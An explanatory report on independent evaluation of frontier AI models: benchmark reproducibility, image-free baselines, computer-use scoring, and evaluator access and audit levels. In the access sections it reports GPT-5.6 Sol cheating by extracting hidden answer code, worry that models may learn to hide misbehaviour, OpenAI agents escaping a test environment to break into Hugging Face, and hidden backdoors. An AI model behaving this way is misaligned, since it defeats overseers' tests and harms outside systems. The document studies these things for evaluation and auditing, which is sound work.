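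The agreement is reassuring mainly for benchmarks like GPQA Diamond, which has fixed questions, single-letter answers and no tools, so testers have few ways to run it differently. Epoch has still found a larger gap on it for an older model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic claimed 65%, while Epoch averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of about 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to the settings but can't say which ones, because benchmark reports often omit the prompt and temperature.

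### How independent runners make scores comparable

Epoch tests different companies' models with consistent settings. On GPQA Diamond, it uses one prompt, an empty system prompt and each model's default temperature, and runs most models 16 times. It publishes its test code, its margins of error and, for several benchmarks, complete transcripts of the answers. Readers who suspect that the marking program missed a correct answer can check the transcript after solving a CAPTCHA, which is meant to keep the questions away from bots that collect training data.

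Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes rankings of AI models, combines many tests into an index. TNW reports that the company's first results for GPT-6 Astra were much less impressive than OpenAI's launch post. Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. On a separate index of coding agents, Artificial Analysis tested Astra inside Codex, OpenAI's coding product, where it tied with two Claude models and trailed a third. Combining tests reduces the effect of any single benchmark's oddities, but the total depends on which tests the company includes. Artificial Analysis changed the tests the day after those results, so scores from the old and new versions can't be compared to tell whether a model has improved.

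ARC Prize publishes its testing code and, for ARC-AGI-3, replays of the games. It now labels each score with the harness that produced it. Its policy requires it to publish results within 30 days of a model's release, and sponsors, who include AI companies, can't delay them. But it runs each test only once. In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and nobody can tell from single runs whether the model really performs better that way or the difference is chance. The policy also limits each run to $10,000, and all twelve Astra runs cost more than that. Repeating the whole table would cost an academic lab about $350,000.

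Using the same harness for every model will underestimate a model that works best with one its developer designed, but a tester who tunes the harness for each model may end up measuring their own tuning. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside testers run both a standard setup and the developer's preferred one and publish both scores, as ARC Prize did with Astra. That seems clearly better than arguing over which score is the real one, though it roughly doubles the cost of testing.

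### What private test questions can and can't fix

Contamination is the hardest problem to detect from outside. If a model memorised the answers during training, a rerun with identical settings will reproduce the inflated score. Outsiders usually can't correct for this because none of the developers that Wan and colleagues scored had properly disclosed the overlap between training and test data. An agent with web access may also find the questions and answers online during the test.

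To prevent leaks into training data, benchmark makers usually keep the questions secret. ARC Prize has public tasks that anyone can use, a semi-private set for testing commercial models, and a private set for its competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the private set as "theoretically free from leakage". The semi-private set is less secure because testing a model behind an API means sending the tasks to the company that owns it. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time.

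ARC Prize compares each model's scores on public and semi-private tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks are easier, so it expects models to score somewhat higher on them. If that gap shrinks over the years, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. ARC Prize also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, which limits the damage from leaks but makes long-term progress harder to track.

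When a benchmark's questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are any good. For example, a larger group of mathematicians might have found the errors in FrontierMath sooner, but Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems that OpenAI commissioned. Secrecy also leaves outsiders dependent on the few organisations that hold the questions. Outsiders can rerun Astra on ARC Prize's public games, but they can't reproduce the scores of 62.7% or 99.9%.

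A private test set also leaves open which harness to use, since both of those scores came from the same hidden games. A developer can still train on thousands of similar puzzles, which would raise the score without any leak. In benchmarks with pictures, a model can sometimes answer an image question correctly without seeing the image, and keeping the questions private doesn't fix that.

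## How do third parties test what multimodal models can do?

In most independent tests of multimodal models, the model answers questions about still images or operates a computer from screenshots. Independent tests of video and audio are much less common, although Google's Gemini 4 models accept both. In all of these tests, a model can score points without seeing or hearing, for example by using general knowledge or clues in a question's wording.

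### The main types of test

The best-known image questions come from *MMMU* (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding), by Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), which collects about 11,500 college-level problems in 30 subjects. One shows a political cartoon with a figure representing the Grange, an American farmers' organisation, and asks whether the organisation's strongest support came from western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists or middle-class managers.

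MMMU-Pro, from 2024, is a harder version of MMMU. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.6% on 1 September 2026 in *MMMU Pro* (2026), a ranking by Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 89% in Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*. The two scores may not be comparable, because Vals AI used an easier format with four answer choices per question instead of the usual ten.

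Vals AI no longer runs MMMU-Pro on new models because scores have reached a ceiling. Sixteen models scored between 87.4% and 90.6%, with a random error of about one point in each score. At the bottom of the table, Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.8%, which is worse than guessing, while the related Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.9%. The low score seems more likely to come from a technical fault in the run than from an inability to process images.

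Some image questions use charts or maps. In one example published by Vals AI, the model must choose whether migration, disease on the Silk Road, Mongol invasions or famine best explains the trend in an image. In longer document tests, a tester might give the model a 60-page report with scanned tables and ask for a summary that gets a dozen specific points right. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, uses real professional documents and similarly detailed criteria. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran it in September, GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 27%.

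Video benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions too. Video-MME has 2,700 of them on subjects such as sport and film, and a typical one might be which team scored first in a clip of a football match. An audio question might be which speaker in a conversation sounded reluctant. That would test hearing better than a question about what the speakers agreed, which a model could answer from a transcript.

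Computer-use tests give the model a task on a real desktop. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the model has to read a guide, find the right amounts among receipts and bank records, look up employee details in an old report, and react to an email that arrives partway through. If the documents disagree, it should ask a simulated user before submitting.

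### Questions that don't need the picture

Someone who knows that the Grange was a farmers' organisation can answer the MMMU question without seeing the cartoon. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reported many such questions in six popular benchmarks. One asked for the capital of Nebraska, and another for the shape of "the round dirt circle".

Researchers gave multimodal benchmark questions, without the images, to eight language models. In ScienceQA, a science benchmark, 57% of the questions were answered correctly by at least six of the models. To build a better test, called MMStar, the researchers started with 22,401 questions and kept the 11,607 that no more than two models had answered correctly. Three experts then checked that the answers depended on the images and chose 1,500 questions, 250 for each of six abilities.

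They also proposed two quantities that a tester can calculate for any image benchmark. Developers often build a vision-language model by taking a language model and training it further on images and text, so the calculation uses three scores:

- S_v is the model's score with images.
- S_wv is the same model's score without images, which is the image-withheld baseline.
- S_t is the score of the underlying language model before any training on images.

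Multimodal gain is S_v − S_wv, the model's score with images minus its score without them. Multimodal leakage is max(0, S_wv − S_t), the number of points by which the model's score without images exceeds its text-only score before it was trained with images. The researchers interpret leakage as a sign that the multimodal training data included test questions.

Suppose a model scores 70 with images and 40 without them, and its underlying language model scores 30. The gain is 70 − 40 = 30 and the leakage is 40 − 30 = 10. The language model could already score the other 30 points on its own. If it had scored 45, the leakage would be zero rather than −5.

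In the study, a model called Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8 on MMMU with images and 43.6 without, a gain of only 1.2 points. Its underlying language model, Mixtral, scored 25.7, so the leakage was 17.9 points (43.6 minus 25.7).

That leakage figure is probably too high. Mixtral's score rose to 35.1 when the researchers put two worked examples in the prompt, which made the model less likely to refuse or to answer in the wrong format. Measured against that score, the leakage falls to 8.5 points. Training on images and captions can also teach a model facts, so even this smaller figure may not come from leaked questions.

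Refusals also affect gain. On MMStar, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 57.1 with images and 13.5 without them, a gain of 43.6. Random guessing would have scored 24.6. A model that sensibly declines to answer without an image therefore gets a larger gain than one that scores equally well with images but guesses without them.

Outsiders can calculate the gain for a model behind an API by running the same questions with and without the images. They usually can't calculate leakage for a current frontier model, because that requires testing the underlying language model, which the developer doesn't release and which may not exist separately.

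### How MMMU-Pro changed MMMU

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) addressed the same weakness in MMMU in *MMMU-Pro*, six months after the MMStar study. They found that Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, could answer a question about labelling the stages of a virus infection in a diagram. The model replied that it couldn't see the image, but picked the option that listed the stages in their usual order.

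They made three changes:

- **Removing questions.** Four language models tried each question ten times without the image. If at least three of the four were right more than half the time, the question went.
- **Adding wrong answers.** Human experts, with help from AI models, increased the number of options from four to ten. They also dropped questions with little connection to their images, which left 1,730.
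- **Putting the question inside the picture.** In a second version of the test, the model gets only a screenshot or photograph that contains both the question and the illustration.

The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the scores on the ten-option version and the screenshot version. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, scored 69.1% on the original MMMU, 54.0% with ten options and 49.7% on screenshots.

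Testers can't leave out the image in the screenshot version, because it contains the question. But a model can still read the question from the screenshot and ignore the illustration next to it. Testers could check this better by blanking out the illustration and leaving the words.

Filtering with language models also gets less effective over time. Yue and colleagues removed questions that the open models of 2024 could answer from the text alone, but later models know more and reason better, and some may have seen the questions during training.

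### Newer models without the images

*Mirage*, a Stanford study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six image and video benchmarks. The researchers asked the questions with the images and then without them, without telling the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images.

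The study gives enough detail to calculate both scores for three of the models on three benchmarks. The first number in each cell is the score with images.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76% / 48% | 68% / 50% | 81% / 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 66% / 44% | 66% / 49% | 78% / 38% |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 62% / 44% | 64% / 45% | 69% / 32% |

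Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them on all three benchmarks. Images raised its MMMU-Pro score by 36 points, twice the gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models' scores with images differ by only 13 points, so anyone comparing just those scores would underestimate how much more Gemini 3 Pro gained from the images.

Asadi and colleagues claim that in every case they tested, a model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Their own figures show two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro. On the medical benchmark it scored 38 without images and gained 40 points with them, and on the microscope benchmark it scored 32 and gained 37.

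The 70–80% figure also needs careful interpretation because it includes correct guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans and guessed at random without them would score about 50%, keeping about 71% of its accuracy. It's also unclear whether all the MMMU-Pro scores come from the same format. The study describes the test as four-option, but its scores with images are 6 to 13 points below Vals AI's four-option results for the same models.

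The wording of the prompt also affects scores. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses more of a benchmark's hidden patterns when it answers as though it could see the image. Testers who publish a baseline without images should therefore include the exact prompt, because a warning about the missing image can make a benchmark look more dependent on its images.

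The researchers then removed every question that at least one of the three models in the table had answered correctly without the image, which left only 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. Lucky guesses would cause this filter to remove many good questions too. If every question needed its picture and three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³).

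This filter also skews the remaining questions towards those where the obvious guess is wrong. On the questions left in the microscope benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected from choosing randomly among five answers. According to the study, these scores should not be treated as absolute measures of ability.

The same researchers gave a stronger demonstration that models can answer questions about images from the text alone. They trained a small language model that can't process images on about 570,000 practice questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average. The result shows that a developer could top this benchmark with a model that can't process X-rays. It doesn't show that the frontier models failed to use the images,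 because they may not have been trained on the same kind of questions.

### A cat in place of an X-ray

Testers can replace an image instead of removing it. For *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), researchers took 60 Italian medical exam questions that required an image and replaced each image with the same blank placeholder. They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The models still received a picture, so the software around them had no missing file to report.

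*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports a test of open models. The researchers replaced chest X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, then asked whether the X-ray showed particular findings. Gemma 4 26B often replied that it couldn't answer "because there is no chest". LLaVA-Med 7B kept all its correct answers with both the noise and the cat, and Mistral Small 4 kept 87% of its own.

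Several other models either answered "no" or didn't answer, and kept between 25% and 41% of their correct answers. "No" is a reasonable answer when the question is whether a cat photograph shows pneumonia, so the correct answers they kept are poor evidence that the models ignore X-rays. Testers need to check what the models answered as well as how many answers were right.

The choice of replacement affects the result too. Gemma declined every such question when there was no image, but answered some when given noise or the cat. A tester who only removed images would have concluded that Gemma always declines when the right image is missing.

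A model's overall gain from seeing images can also hide the answers that the images made worse. *JMed48k* (2026) compared each model's answers to 2,579 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, with and without their images. It sorted the answers into four groups: right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, and wrong both times. If images correct 25 of a model's answers in every 100 and spoil 20, the net gain is 5 points. A second model whose images correct 5 in every 100 and spoil none has the same net gain, but a doctor would much rather use the second model.

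*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes a test that removed the image, the question text, or both. Models beat chance even when they saw only the answer options. They generally did better with the text and no image than with the image and no text. This is partly to be expected, since a model given an X-ray without a question has to work out what is being asked. But the models were also less accurate on questions that depended mainly on the image, even when they were given the whole question.

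These studies don't show that frontier models can't see. Without images, the three models in the table scored at most 50% on MMMU-Pro, far below the 89% that GPT-6.2 Astra now scores with them. But nobody can tell from the 89% alone how much of it came from the images. Neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI lists a score without images next to its MMMU-Pro results, although a second run without them would be more informative than another decimal place.

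Alternatively, testers can ask for answers that are almost impossible to guess. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on transcribing printed scores of string quartets and reported 0.84 out of 1, against 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model without the page would be unlikely to write the right notes unless it had memorised the piece. OpenAI ran this test itself, but outsiders could set similar tasks with newly written music.

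### Why 20.6% and 72.6% can't be compared

Computer-use scores can be hard to compare. In the paper that introduced *OSWorld 2.0*, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 20.6%. Three months later, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark with the same name, but nearly all the test conditions were different.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.6% | 72.6% |
| What earns credit | Finishing a task completely | Each part of a task |
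| Version of the benchmark | 24 June 2026 | 8 August 2026 |
| Tasks | The full benchmark | The subset that works without internet access |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | Whichever level scored highest |
| Who reported it | The benchmark's creators | OpenAI |

Scoring accounts for a large part of the gap. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, such as entering the correct amount in an expense claim or attaching the right receipt. Under full completion, a task counts only if the model passes every checkpoint. Under partial credit, the model earns points for each checkpoint it passes, and its score is averaged over all tasks. Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit on the same runs.

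The model completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. If the completed tasks contributed 20.6 points to that score, the rest contributed 34.2, so the model averaged about 43% on the tasks it didn't finish. It did a good deal of useful work, but a person would have had to find and fix the mistakes, even small ones, because an expense claim that is 95% correct may still not be paid.

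Comparing 54.8% with 72.6% would be fairer, but it would still mix two versions of the benchmark. OpenAI's table has a better comparison, listing 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the same offline tasks, from a run by the benchmark's creators. Astra's 2.4-point lead could be luck on a test with at most 108 tasks, and OpenAI chose the effort level at which Astra scored best.

On 25 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 was first on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, with 44.3% for full completion and 77.7% for partial credit. Five rows down, the same model appeared again at the same effort level, with 31.4% and 68.3%. The leaderboard doesn't explain the difference. Neither full-completion figure matches a whole number of the benchmark's 108 tasks, so the runs may have left out different tasks or averaged several attempts.

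Snorkel AI helped develop the benchmark, so these results are independent of Anthropic but not of the benchmark's creators. Epoch AI reports full completion as its main score, but takes its results from the public leaderboard rather than running the test itself. The software company Steel.dev tracks who ran each test and notes that reproductions without the creators' involvement are still rare. It also warns that Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for Claude Fable 5.1's partial score of 77.9%, so even that score shouldn't be ranked with OpenAI's.

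The marking can vary too. Software checks most of the checkpoints, but a language model judges the rest, which are worth 11.5% of the total. A language model also plays the user whom the agent can ask for help. The original tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used the same Qwen model as the agent, the judge and the simulated user. A model might mark its own work too generously or find its own questions unusually easy to understand.

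Scores on the older version of OSWorld are much higher. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of results that the OSWorld team had checked, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86% in August. But the median task takes a person about two minutes, so that score is no evidence that a model can do an afternoon's work unsupervised.

A computer-use score may not measure how well a model reads a screen, because the model can do some of the work through code. In the *OSWorld 2.0* experiments, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these methods and clicking through windows. A model that can edit a spreadsheet with a program may never need to find the right cell on the screen. This may not matter to customers, but it matters to someone testing vision, who could run the same tasks with the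 programming tools switched off.

### Video, sound and features inside the product

Independent testers now cover still images and documents reasonably well. Artificial Analysis listed about forty evaluations in late November 2026, including tests on scientific images, architectural drawings and business documents. None tested whether models can interpret video or audio recordings, though one tested whether they can create short videos.

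Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models on two video benchmarks, using at most 50 still frames from each video. For a ten-minute video, that is at most one frame every 12 seconds. A model could follow a lecture at that rate but miss a goal in a football match. Testing with frames alone also can't show whether a model connects images with sound.

The lack of tests probably has several practical causes, of which cost is the easiest to estimate. One run of all 108 *OSWorld 2.0* tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $7,800, or $72 a task. Running Vals AI's version of MMMU-Pro would cost at most about $400, even on the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1, judging by the number of tokens it used. Tests with long videos are also expensive because the model has to process many images before it answers a single question.

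APIs limit what testers can compare. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts text and images but not audio, so an audio benchmark can't rank all the leading models. A tester could transcribe the recordings first, but the scores would also depend on the transcription software, and the transcript would lose the speaker's tone. Different limits on file size or video length can force testers to cut the same recording differently for each company.

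Some multimodal outputs are also hard to grade. A program can quickly check a multiple-choice answer about a video, but it can't easily judge whether a synthetic voice sounds sarcastic or a generated picture looks right. Artificial Analysis ranks models' interactive 3D scenes by blind votes between pairs. Testers could do the same with speech, but they would need many listeners for each language and would have to repeat the voting whenever a new model came out.

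Some features, such as live voice conversation or a camera feed, may be available only in a company's app. Testers then have to use the app by hand or build software to operate it, and they can't easily keep the model version constant or repeat a conversation exactly. Testing through the API is simpler, but the results may not match what people get in the app. OpenAI says the output in its own benchmark runs can differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the instructions and tools around the model aren't the same.

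## What access, information and time does an independent evaluation need?

Most independent testers work with publicly available products, often through the same API as paying customers. This access lets them measure what customers get, but not what the model could do without its safeguards or how it behaved before release. They may also be unable to repeat a result once the developer has changed the model.

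### What a public API can't show

If a model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, an outsider can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge, its training stops it from answering, or a separate safeguard blocked the answer. OpenAI, for example, runs GPT-5.6 Sol with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an answer while the model is still writing it.

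Developers also use new models internally for weeks or months before customers get them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A model that is good at hacking could do damage on the company's own network in that time, and outsiders who wait for the public version can't test for that risk beforehand.

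Repeating a test is difficult, partly because outsiders have few ways to check whether two requests made a week apart reached the same model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies sometimes switch to a weaker or compressed version of a model when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone. A developer may also update the model halfway through a test, add a reasoning setting that breaks the tester's software, or allow too few requests to make a long benchmark practical.

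An outsider needs either the weights or the developer's cooperation to get more than this. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, has mostly relied on cooperation. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered downloadable models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

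### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token the model could write next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, and repeats the process for the next one.

With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's output text. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers behind that text, such as the probability of each possible next token. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change all of those numbers and retrain the model.

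Some useful kinds of access don't fit neatly into this scheme. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify several of them differently from Brundage and colleagues.

| What the evaluator gets | Question it helps answer | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model before release | What will customers be able to do with it? | Black-box | Black-box |
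| A helpful-only model, without refusal training | What could someone do after getting past the refusals? | Black-box | Outside-the-box |
| The model's reasoning text | Did it fail, refuse or hold back? | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Probabilities of the tokens | How likely is a rare answer? | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Does it have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out? | Grey-box | Outside-the-box |
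| All activations and weights | Is there hidden behaviour that its answers don't reveal? | White-box | White-box |

Brundage and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for everything around the model, including documents, source code and training data. Because the labels differ, a developer that reports giving "grey-box access" should also list what that access included.

Token probabilities can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 1 − 0.999^3,000 is about 0.95. If the API also gives the probability of each token, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities for that answer and get 0.001 directly. This works only for one exact wording, and a dangerous answer can be worded in thousands of ways.

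Reasoning text helps evaluators explain a score. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning text and a guide to setting up its coding harness. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

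METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) when it excluded the cheating attempts. METR doesn't trust any of these figures. An evaluator who checked only whether each final answer was correct could easily have reported the highest one.

METR was somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model behaved much better, METR might worry more, because training could have taught the model to hide its bad behaviour instead of changing it. Sol already showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't show whether a model has improved or is hiding bad behaviour, and that evaluators would need deep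 access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information, and time. The information includes what the developer trained the model on, how it will deploy the model, what its own tests found, and which safeguards it has added. They combine these needs into three access levels, based partly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

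| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release use, earlier versions, helpful-only versions, reasoning text, filters on or off | Token probabilities, sampling settings, the filters' responses, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | All activations and gradients, the filters themselves, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines |
| Training data | Topics included and excluded | Nothing | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
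| Deployment | System prompt and tools | Non-public settings | Design of the software around the model |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list, with designs and performance figures for the filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |
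| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues set the same 20-day minimum for AL1 and AL2, which is odd because they describe AL1 as giving evaluators too little time to rerun tests or design new ones. They worked from public information and acknowledge that they may have misjudged what companies offer privately.

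In practice, evaluators often get much less than 20 days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a footnote in Charnock and colleagues' paper (the main text gives one week). Other evaluators have had between one and four weeks.

| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | Access one week before release, to an earlier version |
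| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo Research and AISI | A week or less |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | 26 October to 13 November |

Of these, only METR's four weeks with GPT-5 could have reached 20 business days. SecureBio had 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra, including the time it spent writing up its final findings.

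An evaluator can run public benchmarks, try known jailbreaks and reuse old test software in a week or two. Finding out why a model failed a task takes longer, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluator's test harness may have a bug. Someone has to read the transcripts, fix any bugs in the harness and run the task again. If time runs out first, the evaluator could report that the model lacks a dangerous ability it actually has.

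But a longer evaluation can delay the release, and an evaluator who starts 20 business days before launch may have to test an unfinished version. Evaluators could address this by starting early and repeating the most important tests on the final version. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The three kinds of access also affect each other. Hundreds of pages of internal documents are little use to someone with five days to test a model. An evaluator with token probabilities can get a precise result from fewer attempts, which partly makes up for a short deadline. But Charnock and colleagues don't think one kind can fully replace another. Even someone who has read everything about the training data may find it nearly impossible to detect a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) through black-box tests.

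Companies gave METR more information in 2026. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and METR (2026) published its review of that report in March. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on another Anthropic report, the company provided a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a joint pilot that year, and gave more direct access to non-public information than companies had in earlier evaluations, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This suggests that developers can share sensitive documents with an outsider they trust, though METR has worked with some of them for years and a new evaluator might get less access.

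### How sure can an auditor be?

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence people should have in an auditor's conclusions about a company. An auditor can test one model perfectly and still be wrong about the company, which may use a riskier version internally or change the released model's filters the following week. Two products that are safe separately may become dangerous when someone connects them. A company may also protect its public API well but guard the model's weights poorly, so that a thief could steal them and run the model without safeguards.

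| Level | What it takes | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with black-box access and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, with grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | The auditor reran the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sampled areas, sophisticated fraud |
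| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access to all models and continuous monitoring | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring or the chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent verification by several teams, with inspections of buildings and hardware | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

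At AAL-1, an auditor relies mostly on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence but still assumes that the company isn't actively lying. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

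They call the top two levels not yet feasible because an auditor would need reliable records that nobody can produce today. To rule out a secret training run, someone has to account for what all the company's chips were doing, which is technically difficult. Developers would also need cryptographic records that let an auditor check how they trained a model. For AAL-4, the auditor couldn't trust the computers that keep those records, so inspectors would have to verify the hardware and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Governments would probably have to be involved.

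In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Those dates now look very optimistic. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that test AI systems, so they have some stake in a larger market for audits. But they openly acknowledge how little anyone could learn from an AAL-1 audit.

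Even the most serious known incident of 2026 got a fairly limited outside investigation. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). They had seven questions, agreed beforehand, and couldn't query the main model involved. Although they worked on site, their time and access to the model fell well short of AAL-2.

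### Three simulated audits

Giving evaluators more access has drawbacks for developers, so it would help to know how much each kind of audit needs. Evidence on whether more access helps is mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to the API didn't. They also cite a study in which lie detectors that used a model's internals were only slightly better than detectors that didn't.

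Their own study simulated three audits. In each one, the auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, which they trained on examples with known answers and then tested on new ones. They varied the auditor's resources in three ways:

- **Access.** The probe saw only the model's answer, or also the logits or probabilities, or also one or more hidden layers, starting with the layer closest to the output.
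- **Data.** The probe got more or fewer queries to the model.
- **Compute.** The probe itself had more or fewer parameters.

Researchers tried different combinations of query numbers and levels of model access, looking for ones that gave equally good audits. If many queries with little access work as well as few queries with a lot of access, a developer that refuses to reveal its model's internals could offer more queries instead.

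| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 to 3,000 for each language model |
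| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What mattered most | Data and compute | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

Goyal and colleagues defined the fairness gap as the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For example, a bank's model that approves 60% of men and 50% of women has a gap of 0.10. They trained classifiers on artificial data, adjusting the training to produce a wide range of gaps, and then used the probes to estimate those gaps.

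A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit from access makes sense because the gap between the groups' approval rates depends entirely on the model's outputs. An auditor could estimate the gap without a probe or access to the model's internals, by querying the model about people in each group and subtracting one approval rate from the other. If about half of each group gets approved, 50 people per group give a standard error of √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 0.10. With 500 per group, the standard error falls to about 0.03.

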